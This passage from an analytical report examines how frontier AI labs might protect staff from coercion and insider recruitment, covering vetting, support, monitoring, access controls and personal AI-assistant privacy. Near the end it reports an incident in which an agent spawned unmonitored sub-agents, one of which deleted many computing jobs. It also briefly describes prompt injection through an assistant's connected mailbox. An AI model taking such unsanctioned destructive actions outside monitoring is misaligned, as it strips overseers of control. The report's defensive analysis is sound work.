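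Staff will judge these measures by what they have seen happen to others. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, describes staff at OpenAI who took security concerns to senior leaders and the board over several years. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme working. The warnings were about the company's defences, not anyone's private life, but an employee who thinks her colleagues' warnings had no effect has less reason to expect a quick answer to her own.

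Nobody has tested any of these conditions on people facing real blackmail. The case for them rests on the aviation example, a few espionage histories, and the common-sense point that people avoid telling an employer things that will hurt them.

### Help with debts, distress and private accounts

Support is the only one of these practices that can remove leverage. An engineer who pays off a debt with a loan from her employer no longer has that debt as a reason to take a bribe. Frontier labs pay well, but some of their staff have most of their wealth in shares they can't yet sell, and well-paid people can still run up gambling debts.

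Counselling addresses the personal stressors in Shaw and Sellers' critical-path model, such as a bereavement. It may also give the engineer someone other than her assistant to ask whether she should confess. But employees have to trust that their employer won't hear about it. American clearance holders often fear that seeing a therapist will cost them their clearance, though this almost never happens. Between 2012 and 2020, Defense Department officials made about 5.4 million clearance decisions and denied or revoked only 62 clearances for psychological reasons alone. A lab can reduce this fear among its staff by hiring an outside firm that tells it only how many people used the service.

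After an extortion attempt, an employee needs her own lawyer, because the lab's lawyers represent the lab. Her lawyer can tell her in confidence whether she has committed an offence, deal with the police, and try to get stolen material taken off websites. This help matters most to someone who has already done the extortionist one small favour and believes it is too late to stop. A lab that pays for the lawyer will sometimes be paying for advice against its interests, but it still benefits if that advice keeps the employee from doing a second favour.

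Help with private accounts and devices applies at step 2. The lab's security team could give employees and their families hardware security keys, check their home computers for malware, and help them recover stolen accounts. The programme should include families because the engineer's husband may share her computer, and because the files on the defence company's staff also covered relatives.

The evidence for this kind of help is better than for the rest. Google reported in 2019 that no user who signed in with a security key lost an account to automated attacks, bulk phishing or targeted attacks during its study. The keys, like passkeys, protect less against infostealers. Providing them to 4,000 employees and one relative of each would cost $800,000 at $100 per person, about what a lab might pay two or three experienced investigators for a year.

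There is very little evidence that financial help or counselling prevents betrayal. Andrew Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argued in 2016 that employees who feel supported are less likely to become insider threats, but they relied on a few incidents and a small survey. Part of the case for support is that it is cheap and kind, and has fewer side effects than surveillance.

### RAND's measures by level

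RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights also lists the measures that a lab would need against each of its five classes of attacker. Each security level includes the ones below it, and the new staff measures begin at the second level:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Staff measures that it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional opportunists | Security training, exit procedures for leavers, protection for whistleblowers |
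| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Background screening of new hires in relevant roles, random spot checks, software that flags unusual behaviour on the lab's systems |
| 4 | Leading state-level organisations, standard operations | Reporting of relationships, approval for foreign travel, insider-risk surveillance, compulsory holidays and job rotation, review of publications and social media, remote work only from approved places, searches on leaving secure areas |
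| 5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work on insights, tighter travel restrictions, possibly living quarters on site |

At level 3 the lab monitors what people do with its computers, while at level 4 its surveillance programme combines building-entry logs, travel to risky places, unusual meetings, and the content and pattern of communications. The most sensitive staff must also disclose every relationship that could create a conflict or a risk of coercion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the compulsory holidays are meant to catch misconduct, since whoever covers for an absent employee may notice something odd.

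The engineer's affair would fall under the relationship rule. If she disclosed it, the lab could warn her and watch for an approach. If she didn't, she would have both the affair and a broken rule to hide. The rule seems more likely to work when an employee has a new partner who asks a lot of questions than when she is keeping a secret from her family.

Training is near the bottom of the scale because it is cheap, but it may not achieve much. Grant Ho and colleagues tested anti-phishing training on more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system and reported in 2025 that trained staff fell for simulated attacks only 1.7% less often than untrained staff. Recognising a recruiter is a different skill, and no comparable trial has measured it.

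The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether the stricter measures justify their effects on productivity and culture. RAND includes on-site living quarters because they limit unsupervised contact with outsiders, but they would also separate employees from the friends and relatives most likely to notice that something is wrong. None of the staff measures in the table offers financial help or counselling.

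### What the labs were doing in late 2026

Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, while OpenAI went from nine to 22 and Nvidia hired 16. Ma (2026) cites these figures from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* and reports that most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

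OpenAI has advertised for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, to look for threats before they cause harm and combine evidence from logs, access records and interviews. In early 2024 it was advertising for an ordinary insider-risk investigator with three years' experience, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). OpenAI has also hired from the CIA, and an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years runs its corporate security. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff, and that the company says it uses strict vetting and insider-risk monitoring. Neither company has published how it vets people or what it does with the results, so outsiders can't place either on RAND's scale.

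OpenAI also trains its staff to expect seduction. Its briefings have cited an old Russian operation in which women brought champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, followed by other women and men, to see who would give in. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious behaviour in employees' activity and access logs. Facade was therefore already in use while Linwei Ding was copying files.

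Executives are a weak point. In November 2026 Jensen Huang lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive after he admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board doesn't believe the company lost any secrets. US intelligence officials had raised alarms about the relationship, according to Ma. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that companies should teach executives to recognise manipulation and give other people a way to step in when the boss won't listen. Signs of manipulation include a relationship that moves unusually fast and encouragement to keep secrets. Huxiu reported that security teams currently have no veto over executives.

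Government help is patchy too. Military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives complain that the help is one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*).

Almost nothing is public about support for staff. The reports on the labs' new measures describe investigators, turnstiles, monitoring and training, but don't mention debt advice or help for an employee who is being blackmailed. The labs may offer such help quietly, but employees have to know about it in advance for it to affect their choice.

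### Vetting files as a target

A vetting file gathers an employee's debts, medical treatment, relatives and past mistakes in one place. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which then handled most federal background checks, disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. About 1.8 million of them had not applied for a check themselves and were mostly applicants' spouses or partners. American officials suspected China. There is no public case of anyone using the files to blackmail a federal employee, though the CIA reportedly withdrew some officers from Beijing as a precaution.

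A lab with 4,000 detailed files would hold much less, but every file would concern someone worth recruiting. A thief who stole them could go straight to step 3 without compromising anyone's assistant.

The employer already knows what is in the file, which weakens a threat to reveal it. That doesn't help with a spouse who doesn't know, or with people like the 1.8 million in the stolen Office of Personnel Management files who never agreed to an investigation. It would be better for the lab to keep less information. Once an official has decided that an old debt doesn't matter, the lab can record the decision and delete the bank statements. It could also leave the sensitive material with the government and receive only a recommendation. But the Office of Personnel Management is itself a government agency, so this would move the risk without removing it.

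### Monitoring and grievance

Employees who feel spied on may come to resent their employer, and resentment is one of the things recruiters look for. *Stripped of Agency*, by Chase Thiel and colleagues, found that monitored workers were more likely to break rules, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own conduct. In an experiment in the same paper, people who believed they were under surveillance cheated more on a task. Cheating on a task is much less serious than selling secrets, though, and workers who felt fairly treated reacted less badly to monitoring.

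In 2022, Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined the results of many studies of electronic monitoring at work. They found no evidence that it improved performance and some evidence that it increased stress. Workers had better attitudes when the monitoring was open and less invasive. Most of the studies covered monitoring for productivity, which people may resent more than monitoring for security.

A lab can act on this without giving up its logs. Monitoring who opens the training code intrudes much less than reading private messages and is closer to what the lab needs to protect. The lab can also tell staff what it collects and let them explain an alert before acting on it. Real insider threats are so rare that nearly every alert will concern an innocent person. If the security team treats each of these people as a suspect, it will create some of the grievances it is trying to detect.

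### Suspicion by nationality

Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some officials have considered treating this share as the problem. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, including people inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for all of them. Its foreign employees also lost access. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

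Nationality is almost useless as a warning sign. Suppose 70% of a lab's 4,000 employees came from abroad, and four employees, all foreign, had been coerced or recruited. A foreign employee would still have only a 1 in 700 chance of being one of them. If the lab excluded foreign staff, it would lose 2,796 innocent people, many of whom would go to work elsewhere.

A Just Security article proposes addressing the nationality problem with a test from American arms-export rules, under which nationality alone doesn't bar access. For certain transfers, the rules let a company consider a person's "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with a government's agents. This is fairer because it considers conduct, but the test also counts continuing contact with a country's ordinary nationals, so someone whose parents live in Shanghai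 will have more to explain than someone whose parents live in Ohio. The arms rules also include a presumption that the government will refuse a licence for Chinese nationals.

Suspicion also makes foreign staff easier to coerce. If an engineer on a common American work visa loses her job, she usually has about 60 days to find another sponsor, after which she may have to leave the country. She has more to lose than her American colleagues if her employer reacts harshly, and so more reason not to report a threat. If the state pressuring her can also reach her relatives, she may need help that no lab can provide. A lab that wants these employees to report threats will have to tell them, in writing, what it would do about their visas.

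### What the law lets a private employer do

Government agencies can require things of their staff that private companies can't. According to Huxiu, some security officers advise labs to look into employees' finances and social ties, and even to use polygraphs. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using polygraphs, except in some investigations of a specific loss when the employer reasonably suspects the person it wants to test.

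Labs lose little from the ban, because polygraphs are poor at screening. In 2003 the US National Academy of Sciences considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. If the test were set to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people would also fail it. Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

Disability law prevents AI labs from copying most of the nuclear programme. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer can require a medical examination of a current employee only if it is job-related and a business necessity. A federal regulation authorises the Energy Department's annual assessments, but a lab that sent every researcher to a psychologist once a year would have to persuade a court that the work required it. Labs can offer voluntary counselling without meeting this test.

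Discrimination law limits how a lab can act on foreign ties. Employers generally can't treat people worse because of their national origin, and immigration law separately protects many non-citizens in hiring. Exceptions exist for jobs that legally require a clearance or citizenship, but most lab jobs require neither. In 2023 General Motors paid a $365,000 penalty after the Justice Department found that its export-control checks had placed unnecessary burdens on non-citizens. A lab with badly designed checks can therefore break the law even if it only meant to improve security.

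Privacy law restricts background investigations. Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must tell the person what the investigation covers, get their written permission, and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works to counter economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because candidates shouldn't see counterintelligence assessments of themselves. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and send the lab only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state's procedures for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs.

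Withholding the vetting report from the employee, or hiding the reasons for a recommendation from both her and the lab, would make vetting easier but remove a safeguard for her. With a copy of the report, she can point out, for example, that a debt listed in it belongs to someone with the same name. If the lab moved her off her project because of a recommendation whose reasons neither of them could see, she could not correct a mistake and might have a grievance for the rest of her career. A workable rule would need an independent reviewer who can read the whole file and hear her side.

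## Limits on access and on assistants

Vetting, reporting rules and support are meant to stop handlers from recruiting staff. Limits on access are designed on the assumption that some handler will eventually succeed, and they reduce what the recruit can give the handler.

### What one coerced employee can give

Two-person control requires two authorised people for a sensitive action. The engineer can't open a store of model weights, for example, until a colleague approves. A handler who controls only her would have to recruit the colleague too or get her to deceive him. The rule also protects her, because she can truthfully tell a blackmailer that she can't get the weights on her own.

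Administrators can often override an ordinary approval system. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a stricter version at the third of RAND's five security levels. This version splits a cryptographic key into shares held by different people or machines, and the data stays locked until a minimum number of holders contribute their shares.

Short-lived access gives an employee a permission for a particular task and removes it automatically afterwards. This hinders a handler who is waiting for a recruit to collect permissions from one job to the next. It also limits what a thief can do with a stolen login. Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that holders of privileged cloud accounts must sign in again every hour. For sensitive resources, its systems also reject requests from outside approved networks, even if the login is valid.

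In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic closed it the day it learned of it. The contractors could use the models, including one of the most capable, but did not take any weights. If the key had expired every few hours, they might have had to exploit the flaw repeatedly, risking discovery each time.

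Compartments limit what each employee learns. At RAND's third level, each compartment has a list of authorised people and a codeword that doesn't reveal what the compartment contains, and the lab monitors information that crosses the boundary. At the fourth level, each compartment also has its own encryption keys, so someone who gets into one can't decrypt the others. At the fifth level, anyone who works in one of the most sensitive compartments works in no other compartment.

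Approvals and time limits protect weights much better than they protect knowledge. A lab can require a second approval whenever somebody opens a file, but it can't do this for an engineer's conversations, and she will still remember what she read after her access expires. Limits on outgoing traffic also protect weights better, because weights are much larger files. If a lab limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, two terabytes of weights would take more than 18 days to leave. A two-page summary of a training method would take less than a hundredth of a second, and the engineer could also pass it on in person without using the network.

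Most staff don't need to copy the weights, because they can use the model through an interface that doesn't let them read the weights file. But researchers can't improve a training method without seeing it.

Compartments do more to protect knowledge, because the engineer can't reveal what she never learned. If a lab divides 200 researchers and their secrets evenly among ten compartments, the chance that somebody leaks something stays the same, but one coerced researcher can give away only a tenth of the secrets. Separation also slows research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI researchers often have to combine insights from several areas, which makes strict separation particularly hard.

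### When one breach exposes everyone

An invented example shows roughly how much two-person control could help. A lab has 200 staff with access to something valuable, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of being successfully coerced, independently of the others.

- If one coerced employee is enough, the yearly risk to the lab is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.
- If the handler needs any two, the risk is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ − 200 × 0.001 × 0.999¹⁹⁹, or about 1.7%.
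- If the lab divides its staff into 100 fixed pairs, and the handler needs both members of the same pair, the risk is about 100 × 0.001², or 0.01%.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Now suppose that all 200 people confide in the same company's assistant. In any year there is a 5% chance that a breach exposes their records to a handler, and in such a year each person's risk is 2%. In other years it is zero. The average risk per person is still 0.1%, since 5% of 2% is 0.1%, but the risk to the lab changes:

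| What the handler needs | Independent risks | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Any one employee | 18% | 4.9% |
| Any two employees | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Both members of a fixed pair | 0.01% | 0.2% |

When everyone shares a provider, a breach produces an average of four coerced employees in the same year. A handler who has one therefore almost always has another, so a rule requiring two people does little to stop them. Requiring any two employees instead of one cuts the risk by a factor of ten when the risks are independent, but only by about 7% when everyone shares a provider. The risk in the top row falls with a shared provider because the same number of coerced employees is concentrated in fewer years, and the handler needs only one of them in a bad year.

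Fixed pairs still help a great deal, because four random people seldom include a matching pair. But the risk is about 20 times what the lab would have calculated if it had assumed independence.

The lab could fix most of this by pairing people who use assistants from different companies. If breaches at those companies were independent, the risk would fall back to about 0.01%. The lab could also avoid pairing people who might be exposed together in other ways, such as by sharing a home. However, it would have to ask its staff which assistants they confide in, and that list would be useful to a handler.

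Another drawback of fixed pairs is that a handler who controls one member knows whom to approach next. Two people who approve each other's requests for years may also stop checking them. The system could instead choose the approver at random. If each coerced employee made one request, the risk with a shared provider would be about 0.4%, twice that of fixed pairs. But the handler couldn't know in advance whom to recruit, and nearly every illegitimate request would reach an honest colleague.

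The honest colleague also has to read the request properly. Anthropic has a related problem with employees who approve commands written by its coding agent. It reported in February that this review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless and people stop being careful. Access requests could easily become as routine. If the risks are independent and approvers let through half of all illegitimate requests, the lab's yearly risk from single coerced employees would be about 9.5%. If they let through a tenth, it would be about 2%.

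The example probably exaggerates the danger in a breach year. A handler would have to approach more than four people to coerce four, and a single report could alert the whole lab. The 5% and the 2% are also guesses. But the lesson about shared exposure doesn't depend on the exact numbers, and it would apply equally to a theft of the lab's own vetting files.

### RAND's rules for devices and assistants at work

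In RAND's 2026 study, the rules on devices and AI tools become stricter with each level:

| Level | Rules on devices and AI tools |
|---|---|
| 2 | The lab manages the phones and laptops that connect to its research systems, approves browser extensions, and reviews any use of secret methods as training data |
| 3 | Staff can't use personal devices for AI research, even through a secure remote connection, and software restricts screenshots and copying |
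| 4 | Developers who work with sensitive insights can't use outside companies' cloud coding assistants, nobody may share insights through a personal device, and some rooms bar personal phones, laptops and watches |

Staff leave their own devices in secure storage outside the rooms, but they can bring in equipment that the lab manages. The ban on outside coding assistants should be easier for an AI lab than for most companies, because the lab can run its own model on its own servers.

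These rules would keep a good deal of research away from a compromised personal assistant, because a phone in a locker outside can't pick up a discussion and an assistant can't summarise code it never sees. They would also reduce one kind of leverage over staff. An engineer who can't open the training code on her own laptop is less likely to paste it into her private assistant, so her chat history is less likely to contain an offence that a handler could threaten to report.

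A lab's device rules don't stop an employee from picking up her phone on the way out and asking her assistant that evening whether to confess to an affair. The RAND study is about protecting a lab's insights, which don't include her debts, health or resentments. A lab could follow every device rule in the study, and what she confides to her assistant would be no safer.

Governments have often set similar limits. In 2023 Britain's Cabinet Office told civil servants not to put classified or sensitive information into public chatbots. In March 2024 the US House of Representatives barred its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot over concerns that it could leak House data to unapproved cloud services. The US Navy went further in January 2025 and told its members not to use DeepSeek even for personal purposes, but its warning covered only that one Chinese product. People could follow all three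 rules and still tell an American assistant about personal matters such as their marriages.

In December 2024, the American cybersecurity agency CISA published advice for senior officials and other likely targets of espionage, after Chinese hackers had broken into US telephone companies. It recommended encrypted messaging, phishing-resistant logins, and Lockdown Mode, which disables some iPhone features to make the phone harder to attack. This advice would also suit lab staff. It protects the phone and its accounts, but it predates agents like Muse and Dots and doesn't cover what an official might tell such an agent.

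### Protecting private use

A lab can't reasonably order its staff to stop confiding in AI assistants at home, but it can offer advice, pay for better products, and explain each product's disadvantages.

The simplest step is to limit what the assistant stores. An employee can turn off its memory, delete old chats, and use a temporary mode for anything painful. A thief, a court or a company that buys the provider would then find less. But if she turns off only the memory, a thief loses the convenient summary and still gets the full conversations. She also has to explain her situation again in each chat, so the history may end up containing five long accounts of it instead of one short note.

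Shorter retention by the provider also has a drawback, because the provider uses old records to catch attackers. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, even for customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. One reason is that attackers sometimes take over an account or key and use it against the customer's own systems and employees. Anthropic reported that it had caught several such attacks only by comparing many requests over time. For someone in the engineer's position, 30 days seems a reasonable compromise. A thief would get a month of her records instead of several years' worth, and the provider would still have some chance of noticing the thief.

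Connecting fewer accounts is the best protection against prompt injection. If an assistant knows about a lab employee's affair but can't read her email, a stranger can't send it instructions by emailing her. She could connect her calendar but not her mailbox, or connect the mailbox for one task and disconnect it afterwards. The assistant would be less useful, and she might respond by pasting in the emails she wants help with. Those emails would then be in her chat history, though she would have chosen each one.

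Separate identities make her harder to find in a large leak. She can keep one account for errands and another for private matters, under an email address that doesn't mention her name or employer. An outsider who sorts millions of stolen records by employer might miss her. But her conversations may still reveal who she is, especially if she complains about her manager, and a payment card or phone number would identify her immediately. Each extra account also needs protection, and people tend to neglect the ones they rarely use.

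Passkeys and hardware keys stop most phishing, but an infostealer can still copy the token from a session that is already open. The controls Anthropic uses for its own cloud accounts would help here, because a token that works only for an hour, or only from an approved network, is much less useful to a thief. In 2024, Google announced work on a similar protection for Chrome that ties a session to one computer. Hardening an account also creates a risk that the owner will lock herself out, so providers offer ways to recover it, and a weak recovery process gives a thief another way in.

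An assistant that runs entirely on a staff member's own device leaves the provider with no record to leak, sell or hand over. But a model small enough for a laptop is usually less capable, and she would have to secure the laptop and its backups herself. Files stored locally can still be stolen, as happened to the memory files of an OpenClaw user whose agent ran on the user's own computer.

Some services use encryption to keep requests to a large model private. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, sends requests that are too demanding for a phone to servers designed so that Apple can't read or keep them. These services have to decrypt the text for the model to process it, so the user relies on the server's hardware to keep everyone else out. In October 2025 researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secrets from protected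 areas of Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needed physical access to the server, which rules out most criminals but perhaps not a state. Encryption also can't stop prompt injection, because the assistant has to read the malicious text.

Finally, the lab could provide the assistant. It could choose a careful provider, forbid training on the conversations, and have its security team watch for hijacking. But business versions of assistants commonly let administrators export conversations, so the employer may be able to read them. An engineer who knew this would be unlikely to ask the assistant whether to confess to an affair or look for another job. If she didn't know, she would be confiding in an employer that could dismiss her. The lab would also be storing its employees' secrets in one place, where a coerced administrator could search them for the next person to blackmail.

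Many lab staff already face a version of this problem because their employer also provides the assistant they use at home, as when an OpenAI employee uses ChatGPT or an Anthropic employee uses Claude. Strict internal limits on who can read users' conversations therefore protect the lab's own staff as well as its customers.

The arrangements differ mainly in who else could get at her conversations:

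| Assistant | A thief signed in as her | A breach at the provider | A legal demand to the provider | Her employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer service | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, unless it is the provider |
| Encrypted service that the provider can't read | Yes | Only if the protection fails | Usually not the contents | No |
| Model on her own device | Only with access to the device or its backups | No | No | No, unless it manages the device |
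| Employer's assistant | Yes | Yes, if the provider stores the chats | Yes, and also to the employer | Usually |

A sensible policy would reserve the employer's assistant for work. For private use, the lab could pay for a hardened or encrypted service that each employee chooses, without receiving any of the conversations. It could also recommend that staff discuss sensitive personal matters in an assistant account that isn't connected to their email. These measures wouldn't help an employee who told the assistant everything and then gave her phone's passcode to the wrong person, but they would close most of the routes to her private information that don't involve her.

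### What the labs claim about insiders

Anthropic excludes the most dangerous insiders from its security claims. In its February 2026 risk report, it described protections meant to stop most non-state attackers from stealing the weights of its more capable models. It said these protections did not extend to state programmes that specifically target the company, including by compromising an insider. It also excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as those who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them.

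That definition is based on access, not skill or cunning. If the engineer were allowed to request an hour on one of those systems, she would count as a sophisticated insider as soon as a blackmailer coerced her into helping. The exclusion therefore covers most of the people a handler would want to recruit to steal weights. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve such requests, which must make theft harder, but it doesn't claim the rule would stop a determined insider.

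Until 14 May 2025, the exclusion explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That day, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones (Anthropic, 2026). Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the standard. The change weakened the policy but may also have made it a more accurate description of what the company could do.

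This was still the case in August 2026, when, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wrote in its second risk report that no frontier AI developer, itself included, could stop sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers. Anthropic can judge its own defences well and has little reason to exaggerate their weakness, but it is much less able to judge its competitors' defences.

Other labs' frameworks are harder to compare. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework based its security recommendations on RAND's levels, the third of which is meant to stop insiders, but recommending a level doesn't show that a lab has reached it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on evidence available by early June, gave Anthropic a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The grades cover far more than insiders, but the reviewers' complaint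 that such frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits is relevant because outsiders mostly have to rely on a lab's own account of how well its internal controls work.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that all developers have security roughly in line with RAND's fourth level once AI can automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. By then, a developer should also be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees with the highest levels of access couldn't use that access to contribute much to a catastrophe. The controls would have to apply to everyone up to the chief executive. But Anthropic declines to commit to following these recommendations alone.

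One incident suggests that internal controls still have serious gaps. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor those agents, so the company learned of them only from the damage. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. Nobody alleges that the employee meant harm, but a coerced employee with the same gap in monitoring could have given the agents a more harmful task.

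Anthropic's current plans address some of this. In the October 2026 version of its safety roadmap, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027, and to be using AI by then to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. It hopes to complete most of a long list of internal security improvements by 1 July.

Anthropic has also become less pessimistic about isolated networks, which RAND requires at the fourth level for the systems that run the most sensitive work. In May, Anthropic doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much they would slow its staff, though without matching physical security, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. In the same roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of top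 research teams as early as the start of 2027. If that happens, the industry could need fourth-level security months before Anthropic's deadline for its own improvements.
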